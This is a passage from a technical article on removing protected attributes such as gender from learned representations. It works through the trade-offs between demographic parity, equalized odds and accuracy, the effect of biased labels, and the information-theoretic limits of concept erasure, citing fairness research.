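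Total variation is one of a family of measures called *f-divergences*, which compare two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities. Processing the vectors can never increase an f-divergence. Zhao and Gordon use two others, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance, because their square roots also obey the triangle inequality. The proof follows the same path as before, but each outer step is now at most the square root of a group's error rate. Squaring both sides gives

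Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ · (D(Y₀, Y₁) − D(Z₀, Z₁))²

where D is either square root and the labels differ at least as much as the vectors do. This bound is much weaker when erasure is complete. In the example, the Jensen–Shannon version gives 0.06 and the Hellinger version 0.04, compared with 0.4 from total variation. But they can still be positive where the total variation bound has fallen to zero. Suppose none of the women and 40% of the men are surgeons, and Z is a single bit that equals 1 for 30% of the women and 70% of the men. The total variation bound is then zero, while the Jensen–Shannon version still requires a total error of about 1%.

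Partial erasure also trades leakage against lost label information, both measured in bits. Zhao and colleagues prove that a representation that keeps everything about the label leaks at least as much as the label itself, which is 0.119 bits in the original table. At the other extreme, matched ranks leak nothing and lose 0.4 bits. If a fair coin toss decides for each person whether Z uses the profession or the matched rank, and Z also records the toss, the leakage is 0.06 bits and the loss is 0.2. Varying the coin's bias gives every point on the line between the two extremes. A representation that is worse than some point on this line in leakage or loss, and no better in the other, is provably suboptimal, again provided the vector determines the label. The proof does not rule out representations better than those on the line.

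### When the recorded labels are wrong

In all of these bounds, a prediction counts as a mistake whenever it differs from the recorded label. If the labels are biased against one group, a classifier can appear less accurate because it judges more people correctly. Wick, Panda and Tristan argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers recognise biased labels when designing fair models but forget about them when evaluating those models.

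*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes a simple way this can happen. Suppose a company trains a classifier on a hiring manager's past judgments of 500 women and 500 men. In each group, 350 people are qualified and can be identified from their vectors. But the manager wrongly recorded 200 of the qualified women as unqualified. These errors were random, so the vectors don't show which qualified women were mislabeled. The recorded base rates are again 30% for women and 70% for men, although the true rates are equal.

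| Classifier | Mistakes according to the records | True mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the records | 150 | 350 |
| Best fit to the records under parity | 200 | 0 |

Most of the qualified women have a negative label, so the classifier that best fits the records rejects every woman. It disagrees with the 150 positive labels among women and is wrong about all 350 women who are qualified. Under parity, rejecting every woman would require rejecting every man too, for a total of 500 mistakes against the records. Accepting the 350 qualified people in each group produces 200. Parity therefore adds 50 mistakes as measured against the records but removes 350 actual mistakes.

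Erasure can have the same effect without any fairness constraint in training. Suppose Z keeps the information about who is qualified and drops gender. Of the 700 qualified people, 500 have a positive label. An ordinary classifier therefore accepts all 700, because the men's correct labels outnumber the women's wrong ones. If 900 of the applicants were women, with the same rates of qualification and of wrong labels, only 340 of the 700 qualified people would have a positive label, so the classifier would reject everybody.

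Blum and Stangl's theorem has a similar condition on the size of the group with reliable labels. It also requires that the labels not be too noisy and that the best classifiers for the two groups accept the same share of people and have equal error rates. Under these conditions, training on biased data recovers the best classifier for the true data if the training enforces *equal opportunity*, which means that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in both groups. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions, provided the most accurate classifier is already fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions.

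Demographic parity, the condition that complete erasure enforces, works in fewer cases than equal opportunity. If the 200 qualified women are missing from the data instead of mislabelled, 150 qualified and 150 unqualified women remain. The correct classifier then accepts 50% of the women in the data and 70% of the men. This violates parity, so training under parity would rule it out. The classifier still satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts every qualified person in both groups.

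In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick and colleagues added increasing amounts of two kinds of bias to data, wrong labels and missing people. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines their results and notes that all their fairness methods failed when people were missing, except one that also learned from unlabelled data. It also finds that reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others, corrects for missing people but not for wrong labels. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* objected that every experiment used synthetic data and that the successful method assumes the unlabelled data are fair.

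*ABCFair* (2024) tested the idea on real data about school performance with two sets of labels, one biased and one unbiased. Among models trained on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate on the biased test labels and more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels. This is better evidence than a simulation, but it comes from a single dataset, and few datasets have a second set of labels.

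Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume instead that the labels are correct and that the bias is in the other data. In their model, unequal opportunities make one group's records noisier, so qualified and unqualified people in that group are harder to tell apart. This resembles the example in which only the men's biographies revealed their profession. They prove that there are always ideal distributions on which the most accurate classifier is also fair in the sense of equal opportunity. The trade-off remains on the actual data, and proving that an ideal distribution exists does not show that it describes the real population. Under their model, a practical remedy would be to collect more informative data about the group with noisier records.

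None of this refutes the theorem, which holds for both the manager's records and the true labels because its proof does not depend on where the labels come from. The disagreement is about which labels should be used to count mistakes. The fair classifier in the hiring example makes 200 mistakes when judged against the manager's records, exactly the number the theorem requires. The theorem requires no mistakes on the true labels, because their base rates are equal.

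The theorem also shows how wrong the records must be before the cost can disappear. Let m₀ and m₁ be the shares of each group with a wrong label. A group's true base rate differs from its recorded one by at most this share, so under parity

true Err₀ + true Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − m₀ − m₁

In the hiring example, 40% of the women have a wrong label, which is just enough to cancel the recorded gap of 0.4. If only 10% had a wrong label, the true error rates would still add up to at least 0.3.

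How much the objection matters therefore depends on the label. Blum and Stangl mention arrest records, since arrest rates for some crimes differ widely between groups that commit them at similar rates. Errors in labels like these, and in a manager's ratings, may well account for most of the recorded gap. Occupations in Bias in Bios are more reliable because the biographies state them. Discrimination may help explain why so few of the surgeons were women, but the label "surgeon" is still correct for the people who have it. For such labels, the base-rate gap is mostly real, and so is the minimum loss in predicting them.

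## Erasing the attribute only among cases with the same label

Conditional independence avoids the mistakes that demographic parity forces when base rates differ. The vectors must not reveal gender among people with the same profession, but they can still reflect that more men than women are surgeons. A classifier can therefore in principle get every profession right. However, anyone who sees the vectors can use the profession to guess gender.

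### Equalized odds and the perfect classifier

A representation Z satisfies conditional independence if, for every label y,

P(Z | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Z | Y = y, A = 1)

The matching requirement for predictions, *equalized odds*, is that Ŷ must be independent of A among people with the same label. With two labels, women and men must have the same *true positive rate* (the share of surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons) and the same *false positive rate* (the share of nurses whom it labels as surgeons). Equal opportunity, the condition from the hiring example, requires only equal true positive rates.

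If the vectors of female and male surgeons have the same distribution, so do a classifier's predictions for them, and likewise for nurses. Every classifier on Z therefore satisfies equalized odds. The converse also holds, because if the two distributions differed, some set of vectors would be more common among female surgeons than male ones, and a classifier that predicts "surgeon" for exactly that set would violate equalized odds.

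Suppose the original vector determines the profession, and let Z = Y. All surgeons then have the same Z, as do all nurses, so Z carries no information about gender within either profession. A classifier that reads the profession from Z makes no mistakes. Unconditional independence rules this Z out, because 70% of the people marked as surgeons are men. Requiring only conditional independence therefore lowers the minimum from 200 mistakes to zero. Z can also keep information about schooling or location, as long as the whole vector has the same distribution for women and men within each profession.

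### The price in leakage

Let Q₁ be the distribution of Z among surgeons and Q₀ its distribution among nurses. Under conditional independence these are the same for women and men, so the groups differ only in the proportions in which they mix the two:

P(Z | A = a) = pₐ · Q₁ + (1 − pₐ) · Q₀

Subtracting one group from the other gives (p₁ − p₀) · (Q₁ − Q₀), and therefore

d(Z₀, Z₁) = |p₀ − p₁| · d(Q₀, Q₁)

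The distance between the groups is the base-rate gap times the distance between the labels. With base rates of 30% and 70% and Z = Y, the distance between the labels is 1, so the distance between the groups is 0.4. If the groups are equal in size, the best possible adversary guesses gender correctly with probability ½ + ½ · 0.4, or 70%.

No other Z that satisfies the condition leaks more than this, because the distance between the labels cannot exceed 1. A less informative Z leaks less. For example, if Z is a single bit that equals 1 for 80% of surgeons and 20% of nurses, the distance between the groups is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24, and the adversary is right 62% of the time.

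The minimum leakage of I(A; Y) bits, which Zhao and colleagues proved for representations that keep everything about the label, has a short derivation. Someone who has such a Z can work out Y, so adding Y to Z reveals nothing new about gender. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(A; Z) = I(A; Z, Y) = I(A; Y) + I(A; Z | Y)

The last term is the conditional leakage, which is never negative. (The proof in the paper's appendix confuses two forms of the chain rule for entropy, but the theorem is correct.) The equation also shows that, among representations that keep everything about the label, the ones that leak least are exactly those that satisfy conditional independence.

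Under conditional independence, I(A; Y) is also the most information Z can carry about gender, because Z can then reveal gender only through the label. In the census data that Zhao and colleagues used, the label is income, which carries 0.037 bits about gender. Their four representations leaked between 0.068 and 0.109 bits, so none satisfied conditional independence. Even the adversarially trained network, which leaked least, revealed at least 0.031 bits that income cannot account for.

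### When both conditions can hold

Unconditional independence requires d(Z₀, Z₁) = 0. If conditional independence also holds, then |p₀ − p₁| · d(Q₀, Q₁) = 0, so at least one factor must be zero. Either the base rates are equal, so gender and profession are independent, or Z has the same distribution for surgeons and nurses, which makes it useless for predicting profession.

The same argument applies to the decisions of a single classifier. Whenever base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity and has any predictive value must violate equalized odds. The classifier that achieved parity with 200 mistakes, by labelling 250 people in each group as surgeons, correctly labelled all the female surgeons but only 71% of the male ones. It also labelled 29% of the female nurses as surgeons, but none of the male nurses. If gender is completely erased, any useful classifier on these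 data must therefore have different error rates for men and women.

With more than two labels, the two conditions do not always conflict. In the earlier example with three professions, 30% of women are surgeons, 50% are nurses and 20% are teachers, while for men the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. Let Z be a single bit that equals 1 for every surgeon, 0 for every teacher, and 1 for a random two thirds of nurses of each gender. Within each profession, women and men have the same distribution of Z. Overall, Z equals 1 for 30% + ⅔ · 50% = 63.3% of women and for 50% + ⅔ · 20% = 63.3% of men. Z therefore meets both conditions even though gender and profession are correlated, and it still separates surgeons from teachers perfectly.

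This works because matching the two groups imposes only one equation on the probabilities that a surgeon, a nurse and a teacher get Z = 1. With two professions and different base rates, the equation forces the probabilities to be equal. With three or more, it has other solutions. But requiring both conditions is expensive, as the figures for groups of equal size show:

| Requirement | Most information Z can keep about profession |
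|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 1.56 bits (all of it) |
| Unconditional independence | 1.26 bits |
| Both | 0.63 bits |

The single bit reaches the maximum in the last row, because any other Z that satisfies both conditions is a noisier version of it.

### What changes when the vectors are noisy

Conditional independence allows perfect accuracy only if the vector determines the label. Otherwise, equalized odds may reduce accuracy, though it doesn't in the earlier population with 400 ambiguous biographies. There, a classifier can label a random 70% of the ambiguous women and a random 30% of the ambiguous men as surgeons. In each group, it then correctly labels 80% of the surgeons and mislabels 20% of the nurses. It makes 200 mistakes in total, as many as the best unconstrained classifier.

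In other populations the loss is severe. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, prove that for some noisy data, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than one that gives everyone the same label. One of their examples, scaled to 800 biographies, looks like this:

| Biographies | Number | Chance of being a surgeon |
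|---|---|---|
| Women, first kind | 300 | 45% |
| Women, second kind | 100 | 75% |
| Men, first kind | 200 | 75% |
| Men, second kind | 200 | 80% |

The most accurate classifier calls the first 300 women nurses and everyone else surgeons. On average, it classifies 550 people correctly, 30 more than the 520 from calling everyone a surgeon, but it misses 135 of the 210 female surgeons. Equal opportunity would require it to miss the same share of the 310 male surgeons, which would lose more than 130 correct predictions. The best option under equal opportunity is therefore to call everyone a surgeon, which lowers accuracy from 68.75% to 65%. Equalized odds is stricter, so no classifier that satisfies it can do better.

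*Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) derives an upper limit on the accuracy of any classifier that violates equalized odds by at most a given amount. The paper compares this limit with the accuracy of existing fair classifiers on three real datasets, and concludes that statistical differences between groups can prevent a classifier from having both high accuracy and low bias.

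### Training a network to satisfy the condition

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) adapts adversarial training to conditional independence. The method trains two adversaries, one on the vectors of people with a positive label and the other on the vectors of people with a negative label, instead of a single adversary on everyone's vectors. Neither adversary can use the correlation between gender and the label to predict gender, so training doesn't push the network to hide that correlation.

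Their method also replaces ordinary error with the *balanced error rate*, or BER, the sum of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of true positives that a classifier misses). This gives both classes equal weight even if one is rare. The network minimises

BER(Y) − λ · (BER₀(A) + BER₁(A))

where BER(Y) is its error in predicting the label, BER₀(A) and BER₁(A) are the adversaries' errors in guessing the attribute within each label, and λ sets how much the adversaries count. Each adversary meanwhile tries to reduce its own error. Training cannot minimise these error rates directly, so the researchers substitute cross-entropy, with more weight on examples from rarer classes.

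If the two groups' vectors match exactly within each label, every classifier on them has these properties:

- The parity gap is at most the base-rate gap. By the formula for leakage, it equals the base-rate gap times the difference between the true and false positive rates.
- The error rates of the two groups sum to at most 2 · BER(Y).
- The error rates differ by |p₀ − p₁| times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates.

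Suppose a classifier finds 80% of surgeons and mislabels 10% of nurses among both women and men. If 30% of the women and 70% of the men are surgeons, its error is 13% for women and 17% for men. The four-point gap is the difference in base rates, 0.4, times the ten-point difference between the rates of the two kinds of error. Equalized odds therefore doesn't guarantee equal overall accuracy, but a classifier can have both if it misses surgeons at the same rate as it mislabels nurses. When equalized odds holds only approximately, the groups' error rates can differ by at most |p₀ − p₁| · BER(Y) plus twice the largest difference in true or false positive rates.

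Under conditional alignment, Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the total error becomes |p₀ − p₁| · (1 − d(Q₀, Q₁)). Zhao, Coston and colleagues also write that the bound becomes zero, but this is true only if the vectors separate the labels perfectly or the base rates are equal. Otherwise, the bound stays above zero because the vectors lack some information about the label, and conditional independence does not require removing that information.

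They tested the method on the census data and on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. The attribute in COMPAS is race, with base rates of 40% for white defendants and 52.9% for Black defendants. On the census data, their method and two related ones brought true and false positive rates close together across genders. Only theirs also removed the difference in overall error, which stayed at around 12 points for the others. Overall error can still differ when those rates are close because the base rates differ by 19.6 points. Under exact equalized odds, a 12-point error difference would require false positive and false negative rates about 60 points apart.

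Removing that difference made the network considerably less accurate on the census data. The researchers attribute this to the balanced error rate, which gives the two classes equal weight even though only a quarter of the people have high incomes, and so leads to more mistakes overall. If so, much of the added error comes from also seeking equal overall accuracy, and a variant that keeps the conditional adversaries but trains the label classifier on ordinary error avoids it. On COMPAS, where the two labels are about equally common, every method lost accuracy as λ increased, and the researchers' method lost the least.

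### How the data arose

Causal reasoning offers one way to choose between the two kinds of independence. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor *counterfactually invariant* if changing the attribute, with everything else fixed, would never change its prediction. Nobody can observe the biography that the same person would have had as another gender, so they work out what invariance implies for observable data, and show that this depends on the direction of causation.

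If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes a film review to explain a rating, an invariant predictor satisfies conditional independence. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the predictor satisfies unconditional independence, provided that selection into the sample does not depend on both the attribute and the label. If such selection, rather than a common cause, produces a purely spurious correlation between the attribute and the label, the predictor again satisfies conditional independence.

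Biographies seem to fit the first case, because a person's profession shapes what the biography contains. Suppose male and female surgeons are equally likely to mention operating theatres. Among surgeons, such mentions don't help predict gender, but they are more common among men overall because more men than women are surgeons. A classifier can use them under conditional independence, whereas unconditional independence would require removing or distorting this evidence about profession, even though gender has no direct effect on it.

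Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the language model BERT on Amazon reviews while penalizing differences between the groups' predictions, either overall (the unconditional penalty) or within each label (the conditional penalty). In one experiment, the model predicted a review's score, and the researchers altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial attribute correlated with the score. They then switched the attribute and counted how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty, which matches the causal structure, reduced this to 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, and strengthening that penalty enough to make predictions stable greatly reduced accuracy, because it enforces the wrong kind of independence for the data.

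In another experiment, the task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and the attribute was whether the review was positive. In the training data, positive reviews were helpful only 30% of the time and negative ones unhelpful 30% of the time. When the researchers raised both figures to 80% in the test data, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty, here the unconditional one, did much better. They were somewhat less accurate than the unpenalized model on data like the training set, where the correlation was still useful, so the same penalty can lower accuracy on one population and raise it on another.

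A predictor that satisfies the right independence condition isn't necessarily invariant, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often predictions would change if the attribute were different. For example, suppose a classifier labels half of the women and half of the men as surgeons. The data would be the same whether the classifier ignores gender or would flip every prediction if the person's gender were different.

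They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the attribute does not affect. If gender affects everything in the input, the only invariant predictor gives everyone the same answer. Full invariance can therefore reduce accuracy far more than either kind of independence does. The reduced sensitivity in the Amazon experiments is evidence, but not a guarantee, that the penalties can help in practice.

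Conditional independence also depends on the labels being right. If a manager wrongly rates some qualified women as unqualified, and the vectors show which women, then Z = Y satisfies the condition and reproduces every wrong rating. Unconditional independence rules out Z = Y when the ratings differ between groups. It also suits privacy better, because only it prevents a stranger with no other information from guessing gender from the vectors.

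### Low leakage does not ensure equal error rates

Many researchers have erased attributes in the hope of equalising error rates. But a classifier that leaks nothing about the attribute can still have different error rates for different groups, even if every combination of group and label is equally common. Suppose the true and false positive rates are 90% and 10% in one group and 60% and 40% in the other. The classifier labels half of each group positive, so its decisions reveal nothing about the group, yet it is much less accurate for the second group. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) are therefore wrong to argue, in an appendix to *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, that such a classifier satisfies equalized odds whenever labels and groups are balanced.

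Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared leakage with error rates for a standard classifier and seven debiasing methods. The tasks were to predict the sentiment of tweets written in African American or Standard American English, and to predict occupation in the Bias in Bios dataset. They measured leakage as the accuracy of a neural network trained to guess the attribute from the vectors. The "gap" below is the root mean square, over the labels, of the difference between the groups' true positive rates.

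| Method | Tweets: gap | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: gap | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.8 points | 87.9% | 14.9 points | 98.0% |
| Adversarial training | 9.6 points | 78.8% | 9.4 points | 88.6% |
| Classifier given the attribute | 9.9 points | 100% | 9.6 points | 100% |
| Contrastive, unconditional | 11.9 points | 54.2% | 15.7 points | 76.3% |
| Contrastive, conditional | 15.9 points | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 84.9% |

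Shen and colleagues introduced the two contrastive methods, which train the network to mix the groups' vectors, either across the whole dataset (the unconditional version) or within each label. The unconditional version had the lowest leakage on both tasks, but on biographies its gap was slightly larger than without debiasing. A classifier that receives the attribute as an input, and uses it to correct imbalance in the training data, leaked the attribute completely but had one of the smallest gaps.

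Across all methods, the correlation between the two kinds of fairness was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. These figures are less precise than they look, because the researchers fitted a distribution to five runs of each method and drew thousands of artificial points from it. These points add no new evidence about how methods differ. The individual results are more convincing, because one method with full leakage and a small gap is enough to show that high leakage doesn't have to produce unequal error rates.

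Debiasing hardly reduced accuracy in these experiments. On biographies, no method lowered it by more than 0.6 points, though none came close to removing gender completely. On tweets, every method improved accuracy, by between 1 and 3.9 points. Dialect correlated strongly with sentiment in the training tweets but not in the test tweets, so relying on dialect no longer helped.

Two other studies found that bias measured in a language model itself can also be unrelated to how fairly the model performs. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) examines 19 language models and finds that measures of bias in the model do not necessarily correlate with fairness in applications. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard,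 2023) shows that a model's associations between groups and loaded words can be independent of how well it performs for each group.

Leakage within each label is more informative about error rates than leakage overall. Among people with a given label, a classifier's true positive rates for the two groups can differ by at most the distance between the distributions of the groups' vectors. If the best possible probe predicts gender correctly for 55% of surgeons, on equal numbers of women and men, that distance is 0.1, and the share of surgeons a classifier correctly identifies can differ between women and men by at most 10 points. By the same reasoning, the conditional contrastive method fell well short of its goal on biographies. Its typical gap was 14.8 points, so at least one occupation had a gap that large, and an ideal probe would have predicted gender correctly at least 57% of the time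 on equal numbers of women and men in that occupation.

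## When one representation must serve many tasks

The minimum losses described so far apply to one label that the user names in advance. A company that publishes vectors for others to use doesn't know in advance which labels they will predict. One customer may predict profession, another seniority, and a third something nobody considered when the company erased gender. Erasure can preserve all the information about each of several labels separately and still destroy information about the labels in combination.

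### Two harmless bits that reveal the attribute together

Let X consist of two independent fair coin tosses, B₁ and B₂. Let the attribute A be their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match:

| | B₂ = 0 | B₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ = 0 | A = 0 | A = 1 |
| B₁ = 1 | A = 1 | A = 0 |

Someone who sees only one of the bits B₁ and B₂ learns nothing about A, because the other is still a fair coin. As task labels, both bits have a base-rate gap of zero, so the single-task bounds require no loss. Z = B₁ is perfect for the first task and Z = B₂ for the second. But a Z that contains both bits reveals A completely.

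If Z is independent of A, it can keep at most 1 of the pair's 2 bits of information. Knowing Z still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about A, and since the pair determines A, it leaves at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the pair too. Because the tosses are independent, the information Z has about B₁ and the information it has about B₂ add up to at most 1 bit.

The error rates on the two tasks must also add up to at least 50%. Guessing both bits implies a guess about A. Because Z is independent of A, that guess is wrong half the time, and whenever it is wrong, one of the two bit guesses is wrong too. Setting Z = B₁ puts all the errors on the second task. An eraser can also split the errors by leaving the pair unchanged half the time and otherwise flipping one of the two bits at random. This Z is still independent of A, and each of its bits is wrong 25% of the time.

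*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) uses the same structure in a proof about features. In its example of eight people, every classifier that uses just one of two features satisfies equalized odds, but a classifier that uses both can separate the groups perfectly. Whether a feature is safe to include therefore depends on which other features accompany it.

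### The limit on retained information

The argument about the coin tosses has a general version. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that if Z is independent of A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) − I(Z; A | X)

The first term on the right is zero because Z is independent of A. The last is zero because the eraser computes Z from X alone, so Z adds no information about A once X is known. The middle term is the information Z gives about X when A is known, and it can't exceed the uncertainty about X that remains given A.

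The loss is therefore at least H(X) − H(X | A), which equals I(A; X), all the information the vector holds about the attribute. If the vector determines gender and the groups are equal in size, this is 1 bit. That seems negligible for a large dataset such as Bias in Bios. If each of its 397,340 biographies has its own vector, identifying one takes 18.6 bits, and erasing gender need only remove about 1 of those bits.

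But a single bit can matter for many labels. Take several yes/no labels that are each positive for 30% of women and 70% of men, like profession in the surgeon-and-nurse table, and are independent of one another within each gender. Zhao and colleagues' formula also covers the labels jointly if every combination of answers counts as one class. With groups of equal size, it gives these minimum losses:

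| Number of labels | Distance between the groups | Smallest joint loss | Smallest separate losses, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 bits | 0.4 bits |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.57 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 bits | 4.0 bits |

Erasure never forces a joint loss above 1 bit, however many labels there are, but ten customers who each want one label lose at least 4 bits in total. The best representation for the joint task again pairs women with men. It leaves out only one bit, which of the two the person is, but that bit decides every label on which they differ. In the coin-toss example, the separate losses were zero and the joint loss was 1 bit, so neither total is a substitute for the other.

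### Reaching the limit

An eraser reaches the limit if Z and A together determine X. For a deterministic eraser, this means no two vectors from the same group share a value of Z. Since Z must also be distributed identically in both groups, the groups' distributions must be equal up to relabelling, meaning each female vector has its own male counterpart that is as common among men as the female vector is among women. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* constructs *perfect erasure functions* for this case by giving both members of each pair the same Z.

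When the distributions differ, the method chooses a common target distribution Q and maps each group onto it at random. A *coupling* is a plan for this mapping that lists how often each vector goes to each value of Z. Within a group whose vectors have distribution P, the information retained is

H(P) + H(Q) − H(coupling)

so the best plan is the *minimum-entropy coupling*, which splits vectors as little as possible. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable for large problems, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits. Nobody has a formula for the best Q. The method tries each group's own distribution and one from a numerical search, and the groups' own distributions often do better.

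When the distributions differ, deterministic erasers cannot reach the limit. The paper states this of all erasers, but *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) proves that a randomised eraser can always reach it if the vector determines the attribute. One way is to pair each person with a random person of the other gender and let Z contain both vectors, the woman's first. Z then has the same distribution in both groups, and anyone who also knows the person's gender can pick out the right vector.

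The difference can be large. Suppose two groups are the same size, and one has two equally common vectors while the other has two with probabilities ¼ and ¾. The limit is then 0.906 bits, but using either group's own distribution as the target keeps at most 0.656 bits. A Z with three values of probability ¼, ¼ and ½ keeps all 0.906. One of the first group's vectors is split between the first two values, and the second group's more common vector is split between the last two.

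If the vector does not determine the attribute, even a randomised eraser may preserve far less information than H(X | A). *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves that when the data and the attribute are single bits that correlate at all, perfect erasure preserves no information about the data. This applies to an eraser whose only input is the profession in the surgeon-and-nurse table, where H(X | A) is 0.881 bits but the true maximum is zero. In the earlier example with surgeons, nurses and teachers, H(X | A) is 1.49 bits and the true maximum is 0.63. *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) shows how to find such maximums with a linear program.

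Even with partial erasure, an eraser that retains u bits about X must leak at least u − H(X | A) bits about A. It never needs to leak more than u · I(A; X) / H(X), an upper bound it can achieve by publishing the whole vector for a random share of people and nothing for the rest. Zamani and colleagues prove that the lower bound is exact when the vector determines the attribute, so each bit retained beyond H(X | A) leaks one bit about A. In the coin-toss example, publishing B₁ always and B₂ half the time retains 1.5 bits and leaks 0.5. Publishing the whole pair three quarters of the time retains the same amount but leaks 0.75.

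### Retained information can be useless

Mutual information counts bits without regard to what they are about. Suppose that X has four equally common values: female surgeon, female nurse, male surgeon and male nurse. There is no base-rate gap, so erasing gender need not cost anything. The limit is 1 bit, and two pairings reach it:

| Pairing | Information about X | Information about profession |
|---|---|---|
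| Female with male surgeons, female with male nurses | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Female surgeons with male nurses, female nurses with male surgeons | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The second pairing erases gender perfectly and retains as much information as any eraser can, but it is useless for predicting profession because each value of Z covers equal numbers of surgeons and nurses. In the coin-toss example, too, the choice of pairing determines which of the two bits is kept.

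With the original base rates of 30% and 70%, most women are nurses and most men are surgeons, so the second pairing is the only one a deterministic eraser can use to make the two groups match. It pairs female nurses with male surgeons and female surgeons with male nurses, which reaches the limit of 0.881 bits but keeps nothing about profession. With matched ranks, 0.6 of the 0.881 bits are about profession, but that method needs randomness.

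Nearly all real texts have distinct vectors. In a sample with equally many women and men, every vector is therefore equally common, and any one-to-one pairing, even a random one, reaches the limit. With base rates of 30% and 70%, a random pairing joins people of the same profession only 42% of the time, so it loses 0.58 bits of information about profession, compared with the unavoidable 0.4. Recovering the remaining 0.42 bits requires memorising the pairs. Similar biographies no longer have similar values of Z, so a classifier trained on some pairs would learn nothing about the others.

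This affects how to read the experiments in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. The first experiment used two groups of 10,000 artificial three-dimensional points. When the groups had equal distributions, perfect erasure functions reached the limit on retained information with no measured leakage. Linear methods such as LEACE retained a lot of information but leaked the attribute, and two nonlinear methods erased the attribute but lost most of the other information. The researchers measured retained information by training a classifier to identify the original point from the erased representation Z. An arbitrary pairing can do well on this test because the classifier only has to memorise a finite list.

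The tests on real vectors are more demanding. The researchers erased gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. They then trained a neural network to reconstruct the original vectors, which works better when similar texts stay close together after erasure. Their method leaked less than the others, and its reconstruction error was similar to that of the nonlinear methods. When they used the erased comment vectors to predict toxicity, the predictions depended less on religion and the error rose only slightly. This is evidence that the vectors remain useful for one task. The guarantee of perfect erasure doesn't apply here, because it requires the true distribution of vectors in each group and the researchers had to estimate those distributions from samples, in 3,072 dimensions for the comments.

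### Reconstruction plus independence

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim for the same limit without estimating the probability of each vector. They jointly train two neural networks, an encoder that computes Z from X and a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and the attribute A. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for dependence between Z and A. The penalty uses HSIC, a statistic that, with suitable settings, is zero only if the two are independent.

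Giving the decoder the attribute is what makes the two goals compatible, since Z no longer has to supply it. If Z is a deterministic function of X and independent of A, then

I(Z; X) = H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A)

Exact reconstruction means that Z and A determine X, so the last term is zero and Z holds as much information about X as any attribute-free representation can. The theorem describes a perfectly trained network with unlimited data, and Simai and colleagues don't claim that training achieves this.

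Their model of the data adds a stronger assumption. They write X = f(U, A), where U is everything in the vector apart from the attribute and is independent of A. Different combinations of U and A give different vectors. H(X | A) therefore equals H(U), so Z keeps exactly as much information as U contains. The groups' distributions are also equal up to relabelling, because f(u, woman) is as common among women as f(u, man) is among men.

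If U is independent of gender, anything computed from U alone has the same distribution for women and men, so a label whose base rate differs between them cannot be a function of U alone. If 30% of women and 70% of men are surgeons, then either profession depends on gender as well as on U, or U isn't independent of gender and the model doesn't fit.

The surgeon-and-nurse population does fit the model. Let U be 0 for 30% of each gender and 1 for the rest, with U = 0 meaning surgeon for women and nurse for men. U is independent of gender, and U and gender together determine profession, so every assumption of the theorem holds. Z = U is then optimal, even though it contains no information about profession. A further result on steering shows that if no two values of U are equally common, giving the decoder the other gender changes the gender but leaves U the same. In this population, that turns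 a female surgeon into a male nurse.

Simai and colleagues call the independence assumption idealised and test what happens without it. In a simulation, they gave each vector three hidden coordinates and made a four-valued attribute depend on the first one, with adjustable strength. A probe for the attribute stayed near chance throughout. The encoder kept the other two coordinates almost perfectly but gradually lost the first as the dependence grew. They present this as evidence of robustness, and it does show that the damage is limited to information correlated with the attribute. But someone who wants to predict profession from biographies needs that correlated information.

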